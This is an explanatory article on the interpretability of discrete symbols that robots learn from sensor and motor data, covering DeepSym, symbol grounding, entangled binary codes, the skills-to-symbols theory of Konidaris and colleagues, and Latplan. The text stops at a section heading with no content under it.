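# Interpretability of Discrete Symbols Learned from Sensor and Motor Data

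## What a learned symbol is, and what it means to read one

A robot receives information as long lists of numbers, such as pixel values, distances from a depth camera, joint angles and forces at the wrist. A planner, the program that finds actions that lead to a goal, usually uses a much smaller set of true-or-false statements, such as "the cup is on the table". Engineers have often written these statements by hand and then built detectors for them. In a newer line of research, robots and other agents learn the statements from experience. A learning system takes records of what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next, and produces a small set of discrete symbols, often with rules over them that a standard planner can use.

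A symbol here is a discrete token or bit pattern that stands for a set of continuous states, objects, effects or movements. Its grounding is the procedure, usually a learned classifier or encoder, that determines from sensor data which symbol applies. Planning researchers call a symbol a predicate when it is true or false of one or more objects, as in on(cup, table).

People want such symbols partly for safety. In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, a review of robots that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that people can explain the steps of a symbolic computation and prove them correct. They argue that neural networks lack the verifiability, explainability and interpretability needed for safe real-world deployment, and that explanations added to a network afterward may not be reliable enough to persuade anyone to use it on a real robot. The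 review also raises the main reservation about this argument, which is that a correct plan can still fail because the symbols are too coarse for the robot's situation. A proof about the symbols therefore applies to the real world only to the extent that the symbols are grounded in it.

### From a depth image to an operator

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) describes a system small enough to follow from end to end. A simulated arm pokes and stacks balls, cubes, cylinders and cups on a table while a depth camera records them from directly above. When the arm pokes a ball from the side, for example, the system stores a 42 by 42 pixel depth image centred on the ball ($o$), a label for the action ($a$) and the effect ($e$). The effect is four numbers: the ball's shift along two axes, its change in depth and the change in force at the wrist.

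Two networks then train together on many such records. The encoder $f$ takes the image and outputs two bits. The decoder $g$ takes those two bits and the action label, and predicts the effect. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction, summed over all records:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g(f(o_i), a_i) - e_i\right)^2$$

The decoder never receives the image, so all its information about the object must fit into two bits. A layer like this one, whose units output only 0 or 1, is called a binary bottleneck. For stacking, where the outcome depends on two objects, a second encoder takes both depth images as input and adds one more bit. That bit turned out to be roughly a size comparison, with a value of 1 when the lower object is a cup that is larger than the object above it.

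The system can now rewrite each stacking record as a short string of two bits for the upper object, two for the lower, and one for the pair, followed by the action and the effect. The effects are now discrete too, because a decoder with finitely many possible inputs has finitely many outputs (32 for stacking). A decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, then learns to predict the effect category from the bits. This step is distillation into rules, which means training a readable model to reproduce a network's outputs. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a list of tests that must all come out a certain way, and the system turns each path into one operator, a rule for what must hold before an action and what changes after it.

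One of the paths requires the code (1, 0) for the upper object, (1, 1) for the lower one and 0 for the pair. It ends at a leaf that gives the stacking effect a probability of 0.959. Planners read operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard text format for predicates and operators. PPDDL is the version with probabilities. A simplified PPDDL operator for this path, with predicate names chosen for legibility, looks like this:

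```
(:action stack-1
  :parameters (?above ?below)
  :precondition (and (pickloc ?above)
                     (stackloc ?below)
                     (bit1 ?above) (not (bit2 ?above))
                     (bit1 ?below) (bit2 ?below)
                     (not (pairbit ?below ?above)))
  :effect (probabilistic 0.959
            (and (stackloc ?above)
                 (not (stackloc ?below))
                 (not (pickloc ?above)))))
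```

- `:action` gives the operator its name. Several operators can describe the same arm movement, one for each path through the tree.
- `:parameters` lists the variables, each with a question mark. The planner fills them with particular objects, say ball3 and cup1.
- `:precondition` lists what must be true beforehand. `and` requires every item, and `not` requires that an item be false. Ahmetoglu and colleagues added `pickloc` and `stackloc` by hand, the first for an object on the table that is free to use, the second for the object now at the top of the tower. The remaining predicates are the learned bits.
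- `:effect` lists what changes. With probability 0.959 the upper object becomes the new top of the tower, the lower one stops being the top, and the upper one is no longer free on the table. In this simplified version nothing changes the rest of the time. Any predicate that the effect leaves out keeps its old value.

Along with the operators, the planner receives a problem description that states which predicates are true at the start and which must be true at the end. The robot fills in the learned part of the starting state by running the encoders on the camera's output. If an encoder gives a cup the wrong bits at that point, the tower can fall even if every later step of the plan follows the rules.

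Anyone who knows the format can easily read this operator, but will still not know which objects it concerns. Identifying them is error-prone, as the published explanation of the path shows. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe the upper object as one that rolls in all directions and give its code as (1, 1), but the path has (1, 0) in that place, and (1, 1) is also the code they give for the cup underneath. In their table of object types, (1, 0) belongs mostly to cylinders lying on their side, which roll in only one direction, though they relabelled the codes in that table to make separate training runs comparable. So the operator may be about balls or cylinders. The slip doesn't affect the planner, which only matches bits.

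### Two ways to make a network's output discrete

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A hard threshold breaks this procedure. If a unit outputs 1 whenever its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, a tiny change in the input almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the weights that feed into the unit aren't adjusted.

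The Gumbel-sigmoid, which DeepSym uses, gets around this with noise and a soft threshold. Write $\ell$ for the unit's input, $u$ for a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, $\tau$ for a positive setting called the temperature, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the sigmoid, a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The output during training is

$$y = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

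The two logarithms together have the same distribution as the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution, hence the name. With this noise added, the top of the fraction is positive with probability exactly $\sigma(\ell)$, so the unit behaves like a biased coin whose bias the network can learn. The temperature controls how close the output is to 0 or 1. If the top of the fraction is 2, the output is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.99999 at a temperature of 0.1. The formula is smooth in $\ell$, so gradients pass through it. When $\ell$ is near zero, the noise flips the unit at random from one pass to the next. This makes the decoder's predictions worse, so training tends to push $\ell$ well away from zero. After training, the designer can drop the noise and read the unit as 1 if $\ell$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

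Ahmetoglu and colleagues also tried a hard threshold with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the threshold when computing gradients. The Gumbel-sigmoid gave results with lower variance than this method.

The other common method uses a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors. The encoder outputs a continuous vector $h$, the system finds the codebook vector nearest to it, and that vector replaces $h$ in everything downstream:

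$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert h - c_j \rVert^2$$

The index $k$ is the symbol. With a codebook of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an encoder output $h$ of (0.9, 0.2), the squared distances are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45, so the symbol is 2. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient either, so training usually copies the gradient from the chosen vector back to $h$. It usually also penalizes the distance between the chosen vector and $h$, so that codebook entries move towards the outputs they replace and the outputs settle near an entry.

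Ten binary units give 1,024 possible codes, but a reader has only ten things to explain if each bit has its own meaning. A codebook with 1,024 entries has to be explained one entry at a time, because its indices have no internal parts, and index 17 need not resemble index 18 more than index 900. The advantage of bits depends mostly on each one having its own meaning, which neither training method enforces.

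### Grounding given symbols and discovering new ones

The question of how symbols get meaning is older than these networks. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, addressed it to psychologists and philosophers who took the mind to be a symbol system. He defined such a system in eight parts. It has tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens, and they operate only on shape, never on meaning. They combine and recombine tokens, and the system includes both simple tokens and composite strings. The eighth part, which matters most here, is that the whole system must be semantically interpretable, meaning that someone can systematically assign meanings to the tokens, strings and rules, for example as standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

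A person can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but Harnad does not count it as a symbol system because the rule is not written anywhere inside it. The operator above does well on form because its tokens are arbitrary and its rules are explicit. Interpreting one fragment is not enough to pass the eighth test, so a set of learned operators passes only if someone can give every bit a meaning under which all the operators make sense together. DeepSym defines a symbol more loosely, as a discrete low-dimensional vector that a network extracts and uses to predict effects, whether or not the vector has a meaning for people.

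Harnad's problem is that a symbol's interpretation can come entirely from the interpreter. His example is learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up characters only ever leads to more characters. A codebreaker might manage it by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and he takes a purely symbolic model of the mind to be in that position.

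Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. Learned or innate detectors pick out the sensory features that members of a category share, and simple symbols are the names of those categories. Composite symbols inherit their grounding from the simple symbols they combine. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can be defined as "horse & stripes", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

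DeepSym's encoder does roughly the job that Harnad assigned to those detectors, but his network learns from images paired with feedback about their names, which people supply. DeepSym's training data contain no names, and the only feedback is what happened when the arm pushed. A discovered bit is therefore connected to the world from the start, unlike the symbols of classical AI. But those symbols had a meaning for their programmers, and a discovered bit may have none that any person can state.

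Harnad also warned against filling that gap too quickly. He described a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", in which programmers project their own meanings onto symbols and then find them there, and he thought people were especially prone to this with toy tasks. Labels such as "rollable", which researchers attach to a bit pattern after looking at the objects that share it, deserve some of the same suspicion.

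Researchers disagree about how far the grounding problem extends. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) interprets it as aimed only at symbolic AI. The philosopher John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules, was also aimed at neural networks. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) treats grounding as a problem that designers create when they write a symbol system in advance and install it in a robot. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, would replace the problem. They object that Harnad's formulation doesn't distinguish words from internal tokens and leaves out how meanings change over time and differ between communities. They focus on symbols that people share, such as words, gestures and traffic signs. The bits in a planning operator are internal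 tokens, and DeepSym's training doesn't require them to correspond to anyone's words.

Robotics research divides in practice between grounding given symbols and discovering new ones, and Ugur and colleagues organise part of their review around this distinction. (They use "symbol grounding problem" more loosely than Harnad did, to mean the difficulty of capturing a robot's experience in symbols and rules fixed beforehand.) To ground a given symbol, an engineer chooses a predicate such as on(x, y), with its name and intended meaning, before training starts. A network then learns when the predicate holds, for instance from images or from the outlines of objects in video. Ugur and colleagues judge that the fixed vocabulary limits this method to well-structured environments and tasks.

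In the second kind, the network forms the categories itself. Ugur and colleagues sort these perceptual symbols by what the training optimises. Some systems group similar sensor readings, with no guarantee that the groups will help a planner. Others, including DeepSym, optimise the prediction of an action's effect, which makes the symbols useful for one step. The most recent systems optimise planning performance directly. None of these objectives includes human readability, so symbols that serve an agent's predictions may still be hard for people to read.

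### Three questions about a learned symbol

"Interpretable" covers three questions that are better asked separately: whether people can read the rules, whether they can state what each symbol means, and whether they can check that a symbol is true of the world when the agent's grounding indicates that it is.

The stacking operator does well on the first question. It does well on the second only if someone has looked at many objects with the code (1, 0) and worked out what they share. A symbol can also do well on the second question and fail the third. For example, an engineer may define on(cup, table) in plain words, but the classifier behind it may also fire when the gripper is holding the cup two centimetres above the table. The plan then goes wrong even though the rules are readable and the meaning is clear. For a symbol without a stated meaning, the third question can be only partly answered,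 because a tester can check whether the predicted effects follow but has nothing else to compare the symbol with.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets three premises for a model to be interpretable to a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The person and the model must agree on what each concept means. The concepts alone must determine the output, so if a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the label. Finally, the rules must be simple enough for the person to work through, which a rule with a thousand conditions is not.

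A binary bottleneck always satisfies the second premise for its own predictions, because the bits and the action together determine the predicted effect. The length of rules falls under the question about reading them. The premise about agreement covers two of the questions above. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the model must classify an object as round if the user considers it round, which requires both a shared meaning of "round" and a correct classification of that object. For robots, it is useful to separate these requirements because they fail for different reasons. Even when a symbol has the right meaning, a bad camera angle may lead to a wrong classification.

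### Two codes for the same objects

An invented example shows why the second question can be hard to answer for a discrete symbol even when the symbol works perfectly. Objects differ only in whether they are round and whether they are large. Code A has one bit for each property. Code B keeps the bit for "large" but replaces the bit for "round" with the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two properties, which is 1 when exactly one of them holds.

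| Object | Round | Large | Code A (round, large) | Code B (round XOR large, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Beach ball | yes | yes | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Die | no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Crate | no | yes | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both codes give each of the four objects a different pattern, so they carry the same information. In code B, an object is round when the bits differ. A decoder with one hidden layer can learn to make that comparison, and it will then predict exactly the same effects from B as from A. A training loss that measures only prediction error, as DeepSym's does, will then be the same for both codes.

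The rule "it rolls if it is round" takes a single test in code A, whether the first bit is 1. In code B it becomes "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1". A decision tree splits this rule over two paths, and a PDDL domain built from those paths splits it over two operators. The number of rules grows quickly when more bits are involved. An exclusive-or of five bits takes sixteen rules of five conditions each.

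Code B is not unusual. There are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit patterns to the four kinds of object. In eight of them, each bit tracks a different property, possibly with the bits swapped or with 0 and 1 exchanged. In the other sixteen, one bit is the exclusive-or of the two properties, or its negation. Real training may make some assignments more likely than others, but prediction error alone gives no reason to expect one of the eight.

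Code B's bits are also easy to misname by inspection. Among small objects, the first bit is 1 for exactly the round ones. A person who tests it on marbles, dice, beads and sugar cubes will call it "round", and that label will fit every object tested. But the label is wrong for every large object.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a definition that separates the two codes. They picture a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, and a display of the machine's internal variables. The person turns a knob and watches what moves. If it is plain which variable goes with which knob, the person can transfer the concept's name to the variable. Formally, each machine variable $M_j$ that is supposed to be interpretable must be a function of a single human concept $G_{\pi(j)}$, plus independent noise:

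$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

As long as that one concept stays fixed, $M_j$ must not change when someone intervenes to change the others. As the concept increases, the average value of $M_j$ must either only rise or only fall. Every concept on the person's list must also have at least one corresponding variable. A symbol is therefore aligned with a human concept when it varies with that concept and not with the others the person uses.

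Code A passes because changing whether the object is large, while keeping its roundness fixed, changes only the second bit. In code B, the same change flips both bits, and the first goes up or down depending on whether the object is round. The first bit therefore depends on both size and roundness, so it can't be named after either one.

The first condition amounts to what machine-learning researchers call disentanglement, and Marconato and colleagues stress that it is not enough. A variable could depend only on temperature and still scramble the scale so much that nobody could tell hot from cold by looking at it. The second condition adds little for a noiseless bit that tracks a yes/no concept, because it excludes only a bit that never changes. It matters more for symbols with many values.

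They also offer a looser version in which a block of variables may jointly represent a block of concepts, provided the mapping is invertible and the person can follow it in their head. Code B might qualify, because a table with four rows is easy to learn. Ten thoroughly mixed bits would need a table with 1,024 rows, which few people could work with.

Making symbols discrete does not by itself make them aligned. Code B consists entirely of bits, yet it mixes its factors completely. Marconato and colleagues attribute concept leakage, where a variable meant for one concept also carries information about another, to a failure to keep relevant and irrelevant factors apart. Some researchers had attributed it to the use of continuous variables for yes/no concepts. Marconato and colleagues also treat alignment as relative to a particular person, since a word like "intraepithelial" is useful in an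 explanation for a doctor but meaningless to most patients.

The knob test requires changing one property while holding the others fixed. This is easy in a simulator, where a script can enlarge a ball without changing its shape. A working robot's log contains only the objects the robot happened to encounter. If nearly all of them were small, code B's first bit will seem to mean "round" until the log includes a large ball.

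## Symbols defined by a robot's own skills

DeepSym starts with a fixed number of bits, and training determines what they stand for. In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) instead started with a robot that already has a set of motor skills, such as driving to a table or opening a door, and asked which symbols a planner would need to sequence those skills. They concluded that the skills and the environment completely determine the symbols. The same three researchers presented the full theory and a test on a real robot in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018).

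### How sets of states decide whether a plan can run

A skill in this framework has a controller that issues motor commands, a condition for stopping, and an initiation set, which contains every state in which the skill can start. A state is the full list of low-level values, such as positions and joint angles. The robot can determine whether a skill can start in its current state, but it does not have the full initiation set in advance.

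A symbol names a test on states, and therefore also the set of states that pass it. Logical operations on symbols match operations on sets. "And" takes the intersection of two sets, "or" takes their union, and "not" takes everything outside a set. A planner can also check whether set A lies inside set B by checking whether any state is in A but outside B.

An invented example shows how this works. A robot moves along a ten-metre corridor with a door at the five-metre mark, and its state consists of its position and whether the door is open. The skill "go to door" can start anywhere and always stops between 4.9 and 5.1 metres. The skill "open door" can start between 4.8 and 5.2 metres if the door is closed. The robot is somewhere in the first two metres, and the door is closed. To find out whether it can certainly go to the door and then open it, the planner does the following:

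1. It checks that the set of possible start states lies inside the initiation set of "go to door". It does, since that skill can start anywhere.
2. It computes the image, which is the set of all states the robot could be in afterwards. "Go to door" changes only the position, so the planner drops the restriction on position from the start set, which leaves "door closed". It then intersects this with the skill's effect set, "between 4.9 and 5.1 metres".
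3. It checks that the image lies inside the initiation set of "open door". It does, so the plan can run.

Write $Z_0$ for the start set, $I_o$ for the initiation set of skill $o$, and mask$(o)$ for the list of variables that the skill changes. The image is then

$$Z_1 = \text{Project}(Z_0, \text{mask}(o_1)) \cap \text{Effect}(o_1)$$

where Project removes any restriction on the listed variables. The plan can run exactly when $Z_0 \subseteq I_{o_1}$ and $Z_1 \subseteq I_{o_2}$. For longer plans, the planner repeats steps 2 and 3. It treats the goal as one more skill, which does nothing and can start only in a goal state.

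### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is that if a planner can represent each skill's initiation set and compute images, it can decide whether any sequence of the given skills is certain to run from any start set. The proof repeats the procedure above for each step.

Konidaris and colleagues also argue that these abilities are necessary. The procedure gives an if-and-only-if test, so any other correct test must agree with it for every pair of consecutive skills. In the 2014 paper they concede that a different test may work in some environments, for instance if every skill flips a set of bits that show which skills can run next. They reply that someone can always construct an environment in which the alternative test is wrong. The symbols are therefore necessary for a method that has to work in every environment, but a particular robot in a particular kitchen might manage with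 others.

The result takes the skills as given and assumes the state contains everything relevant, with nothing hidden. It covers fixed sequences of skills, without branches such as "if the door is stuck, try the window".

Computing images can also be arbitrarily hard. If a skill sends every start state to its own unrelated end state, the image has no short description. The practical method therefore requires skills that set the variables they change to roughly the same values from any start state. The designer or a learning program can often split a skill that lacks this property into versions that have it, for example by replacing "walk through the door you are facing" with one skill per door.

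A weaker condition is often enough. A hand moving to a button may stop slightly to its left or right depending on where it started, which is harmless if the button can be pressed from both places. The symbols may then include states the robot cannot reach, but they can still be used to determine correctly whether any plan can run. Konidaris and colleagues call such a model "suitable", and call a model "sound" only if its predicted sets are exactly right.

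To write this in PDDL, the program groups state variables that the same skills change, then makes a symbol for each skill's effect on each group. The number of symbols grows exponentially in the worst case, but it stays small if each skill's effects on different groups are independent.

They first tried this in a simulated playroom, where an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker can press buttons, throw a ball and make a toy monkey cry out. The program produced 20 symbols from 33 state variables and 20 skills. A standard planner then took under 3 milliseconds to find the 13-step plan for making the monkey cry out.

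For this demonstration, Konidaris and colleagues wrote the tests by hand as decision trees over named variables. The test for `symbol1` checks whether the hand is within 0.05 units of the green button in both directions, a condition a person can read directly.

They then learned the same kind of tree from 5,000 examples. In the tree for pressing the green button, the limit on one side was about 0.046. A hand that stops at 0.048 can press the button, but the learned test excludes it, so a planner that accepts only plans that are certain to work may reject one that would succeed. Konidaris and colleagues still describe the learned set as approximately "the hand and eye are over the green button, and the light is on". This is a fair description, although an error too small to change it can still make planning fail.

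### Distributions in place of sets

This fragility is one reason the three researchers replaced sets with probabilities in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (2015). Sets also give every possible outcome equal importance, and they can't distinguish a plan that works 95% of the time from one that never works.

In the probabilistic version, an effect symbol names a probability distribution over the states in which the robot may end up. A precondition symbol names a function that gives, for each state, the probability that the skill can start there. In reality the skill either can or can't start in a given state, so this probability expresses the robot's uncertainty about states it hasn't tried. The chance that a whole plan can run is a product over its steps:

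$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \int P(s \in I_{o_j})\, Z_{j-1}(s)\, ds$$

Here $Z_{j-1}$ is the distribution over states just before step $j$. Suppose "go to door" becomes less precise and stops anywhere between 4.7 and 5.1 metres with equal probability. The set test rejects the plan because some of these positions are below 4.8 metres. The probabilistic test gives the second step a 75% chance.

Both kinds of symbol can be learned from a log of executed skills that records the state before and after each skill, and which skills could start in each state. A clustering algorithm groups each skill's end states and splits the skill into versions where different starting situations lead to different outcomes. For each version, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) learns the precondition, and an added step turns its scores into probabilities. Kernel density estimation learns the effect by placing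 a small bump of probability on every recorded end state and summing the bumps.

Konidaris and colleagues tested this on the Treasure Game, a small computer game with ladders, doors, handles, a key and a lock. The agent has to fetch the treasure and return to its starting point, which takes at least 42 skills, or about 3,800 elementary moves.

The 2018 paper adds a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a depth camera. The robot works in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a water bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. When the light is on, it is too bright for the robot to find the bottle. An open cupboard door blocks the switch, and the robot needs both hands free to open the cupboard or the cooler.

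| | Treasure Game | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 9 | 30, after compressing the depth data |
| Skills supplied | 9 | 10 |
| Skill executions recorded | 4,000, chosen at random | 167, chosen by hand |
| Skills after splitting | 39 | 12 |
| Symbols | 30 | 12 in the published operators |
| Operators | 345 | 12 |
| Planning time | 35 to 181 milliseconds | 4 to 5 milliseconds |

The robot planned around these restrictions. To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard and only then went back for the bottle. Planning was fast, but aligning the camera images sometimes took up to 45 seconds. Konidaris and colleagues call the experiment a "very limited demonstration" in an environment engineered for simplicity. They had to add a basic memory for things the camera couldn't currently see, because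 the theory doesn't allow for facts hidden from the robot.

### Finding out what the symbols mean

The robot's operator for taking the bottle out of the cupboard, `pick_up2`, is short. This table gives its content without the PPDDL punctuation:

| Part of `pick_up2` | Content |
|---|---|
| Required beforehand | `symbol1`, `symbol3`, `symbol5`, `symbol6` and `symbol11` are all true |
| Outcome with probability 0.9441 | `symbol2` becomes true, `symbol3` becomes false, and the reward drops by 53.42 |
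| Outcome with probability 0.0559 | Nothing changes |

The outcome in which nothing changes accounts for the estimated chance that the skill can't start even though the listed symbols are true. The drop in reward is the expected penalty for taking the action. The rest can't be understood without knowing what each symbol means, and the learned groundings don't show this directly. They are density estimates over joint angles and compressed depth data, which are much harder to read than the playroom's decision trees.

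Konidaris and colleagues drew 200 sample states from each symbol's distribution and turned them into pictures. For a symbol about the robot's position, they drew 200 circles on a map. For one about its arms, they averaged 200 images of the robot. For the cupboard and cooler, they rebuilt a three-dimensional grid from each sample and set each cell's opacity to the fraction of samples in which it was filled. They then chose names for the symbols by looking at the pictures.

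| Symbol | What the samples show | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `symbol1` | Positions in front of the cupboard | At the cupboard |
| `symbol2` | Left arm in its carrying position | Holding an object |
| `symbol3` | Both arms stowed | Holding nothing |
| `symbol5` | Cupboard with its door open | Cupboard open |
| `symbol6` | Switch upright | Light off |
| `symbol11` | No bottle in the cooler | Bottle not in the cooler |

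These names help a reader follow the operator and find mistakes in others. The operator for driving to the cupboard includes a 4% chance that the trip turns the light off, which Konidaris and colleagues trace to a compression error in a single recorded transition. The operator for closing the cupboard includes a 24% chance that the light comes on, which they don't discuss. Both effects are hard to notice when written as `symbol6` and `symbol7`, but they look suspicious once `symbol7` is named "light on".

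A reader can't tell from the code alone whether such a claim is true, though. The 8% chance of failure in the operator for opening the cooler looks just like the errors, but it comes from a real failure. In one of thirteen attempts, the robot pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut.

Sometimes only a combination of symbols has an obvious name. In the Treasure Game, separate symbols describe the agent's horizontal and vertical positions. One operator for jumping left requires one of each, `symbol28` and `symbol29`, which Konidaris and colleagues read together as "on top of the concrete block in the centre". This resembles Marconato and colleagues' looser definition of alignment, in which a block of variables may share a meaning.

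### What the samples can miss

Oddly, the last condition in `pick_up2`, the action that takes the bottle from the cupboard, is that the bottle is not in the cooler. No symbol stands for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because there is only one bottle and it can be in only three places. If it is in neither the cooler nor the gripper, it must be in the cupboard.

The name for `symbol11` is correct, and so are its samples. But if someone takes the bottle out of the room, the planner will still predict that the robot will find it in the cupboard. If someone puts a second bottle in the cooler, the planner can't use this operator, even when a bottle is in plain view in the cupboard. The operator depends on a fact about the training environment that doesn't appear in any picture of the symbol.

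"Holding an object" has a related weakness, because the arm variables in the robot's state are twelve joint angles, and none of them measures whether the fingers have closed on anything. The symbol stands for an arm position that coincided with holding the bottle during training. If the robot missed the bottle and then raised its arm as usual, the symbol would probably still be true.

Samples are also a poor way to find rare states. A region that holds 1% of a symbol's probability has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 samples, the number used for the game. With 200 samples, the chance is still 13%. Averaging the samples makes rare states even harder to see, since a grid cell filled in two of 200 samples is almost transparent. More samples also can't reveal situations the robot never met, because the density estimate puts nearly all its probability close to the recorded states.

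Pictures can also include details that aren't part of the symbol. A symbol about the cupboard door doesn't depend on the switch or on the cupboard's contents, but a picture of the cupboard has to show them in some state. Konidaris and colleagues filled in these other variables with values drawn from the data. A viewer has to know which parts of the picture belong to the symbol and ignore the rest, including smudges caused by errors in the depth camera's readings of the cooler's shiny black handle. If two things always changed together in the log, a viewer can't tell from the picture which of them matters.

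Sampling from effect symbols also leaves the precondition classifiers mostly unexamined. In the Treasure Game, the classifier for climbing down the top ladder learned, in effect, that the skill can start anywhere high enough on the screen. The only open square at that height had the ladder in it, so the data contained no counterexamples. The error did no harm in that layout, but it would if someone removed a block beside the ladder. This kind of overgeneralisation is one reason many of the 345 operators cover combinations of symbols that the agent can't reach.

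### Why a usable symbol may have no name

The theorem guarantees that the right sets are enough to evaluate plans. The proof works for sets of any shape, whether or not people have words for them. Suppose a gripper can lift only small round objects and large angular ones. The precondition of "lift" is then the exclusive-or of "round" and "large". A symbol for that set would satisfy the theorem, but a person would find it as hard to interpret as code B in the invented example of marbles and crates.

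Realistic skills can have preconditions that are even harder to describe. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a grasping skill that uses a motion planner. The skill can start only if there is a free path to the object, which depends on the exact position of everything in front of the robot. The states where such a path exists may have nothing else in common that a person could put into words.

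These symbols have an advantage over DeepSym's bits because each one comes with a description in terms of the skills. A precondition describes where a skill can start, and an effect describes where the skill leaves the robot. These descriptions are true apart from learning errors, but they are more useful to someone who knows the skills well than to someone who wants to know whether the robot will try to pick up a full glass.

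The symbols in the robot experiment probably also got good names in large part because of the skills. People designed "open the cooler" and "turn the switch off", and each of these skills changes one thing that people already had a word for. Konidaris and colleagues point out that the choice of skills strongly affects the symbols. A robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs symbols like "at the left wall", while a robot in the same room that follows walls until it reaches a corner or a door needs symbols like "in the lower left corner". The theory applies equally to skills that a robot discovers through practice, but those may start and stop in places that mean nothing to anyone. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues similarly object that symbols learned for a robot's own planning needn't make sense to its users.

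### Symbols that carry over to new tasks

A symbol such as "between 4.9 and 5.1 metres" is useless in another corridor. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) addresses this by learning symbols from the agent's own point of view. In the paper's introductory example, a robot moves around a building and senses only nearby walls and windows. It learns three symbols, which the researchers named `window-junction`, `wall-junction` and `dead-end` after looking at the views each symbol covered.

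These names are easier to understand than a cloud of map coordinates, but the rules they appear in can mislead. The learned rule for moving inward from a dead end gives a 50% chance of reaching a window junction and a 50% chance of a wall junction. Several dead ends look identical from the inside, and the result depends on which one the robot is in, so the movement itself isn't random.

James and colleagues solved this by adding a number for the region, as in `dead-end(5)`, and proved that the symbol and number together are enough for planning. When the robot enters a new building, it keeps its general rules and learns only how the numbered regions connect, by counting how often one region follows another. James and colleagues call the numbers "completely arbitrary".

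James and colleagues also tested the method on a rod that slides along a track between blocks, using ten random layouts. In each layout, the agent collected samples in batches of 250 until its model gave correct two-step plans an average likelihood above 0.75. Reusing the general rules reduced the samples needed for a new task. One rule for turning the rod upward requires two symbols, one for the rod's angle alone and one independent of the angle. They read the two together as "left of a wall, facing down".

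Reuse probably does make symbols somewhat easier to read. A reader who works out what `dead-end` means in one building doesn't have to do it again in the next, and may discover there that the name was wrong. But the reader has to look up the region numbers again in each building, and can't tell where a plan leads without them.

James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, attached symbols to objects instead. Their agent learned operators that apply to any object of a given type, first in a two-dimensional crafting game and then in the video game Minecraft, where it also learned the types from pixels. It can reuse what it learned in tasks with the same types of objects. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), a summary of work on agent-centred and object-centred symbols, says that reuse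 reduces the number of interactions needed with the environment, but doesn't claim that it improves readability. People should still have less to read, since one operator for all doors can replace a separate operator for each door. However, a learned type also has no name, so someone has to look at its members and decide whether "door" describes them.

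## Unnamed propositions learned from pairs of images

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) presents Latplan, a planning system that starts without any named actions, whereas Konidaris and colleagues started with skills that people had designed and named. Latplan receives pairs of images, one from before a change and one from after, with no record of what caused it.

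Latplan issues no motor commands, so its symbols come only from sensor data, in this case images drawn by a program. Most of the images show puzzles. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three grid, and a move slides a tile into the one empty square. Latplan's main version of this puzzle uses handwritten digits, with a 0 for the empty square, in a 42-by-42-pixel image. Other versions use pieces of a photograph of a mandrill or a spider. In LightsOut, pressing a light toggles it and its direct neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off.

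### Compressing an image into bits

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Latplan's encoder turns the 1,764 pixel values of an 8-puzzle image into 36 bits, and its decoder rebuilds the image from those bits alone. The middle layer uses the same kind of Gumbel noise as DeepSym's. The training program also corrupts the input images, which makes the encoder less sensitive to small disturbances.

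Asai and Fukunaga trained the network on 36,000 images. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, which need at least 19 bits, so 36 bits are more than enough. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and makes no reference to tiles, digits or squares. Latplan's bits have to preserve everything visible in the image, whereas DeepSym's had to carry only what mattered for an action's effect. The encoder may spread a fact like "the 3 is in the top left corner" over any number of bits.

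### Learning rules from before-and-after pairs

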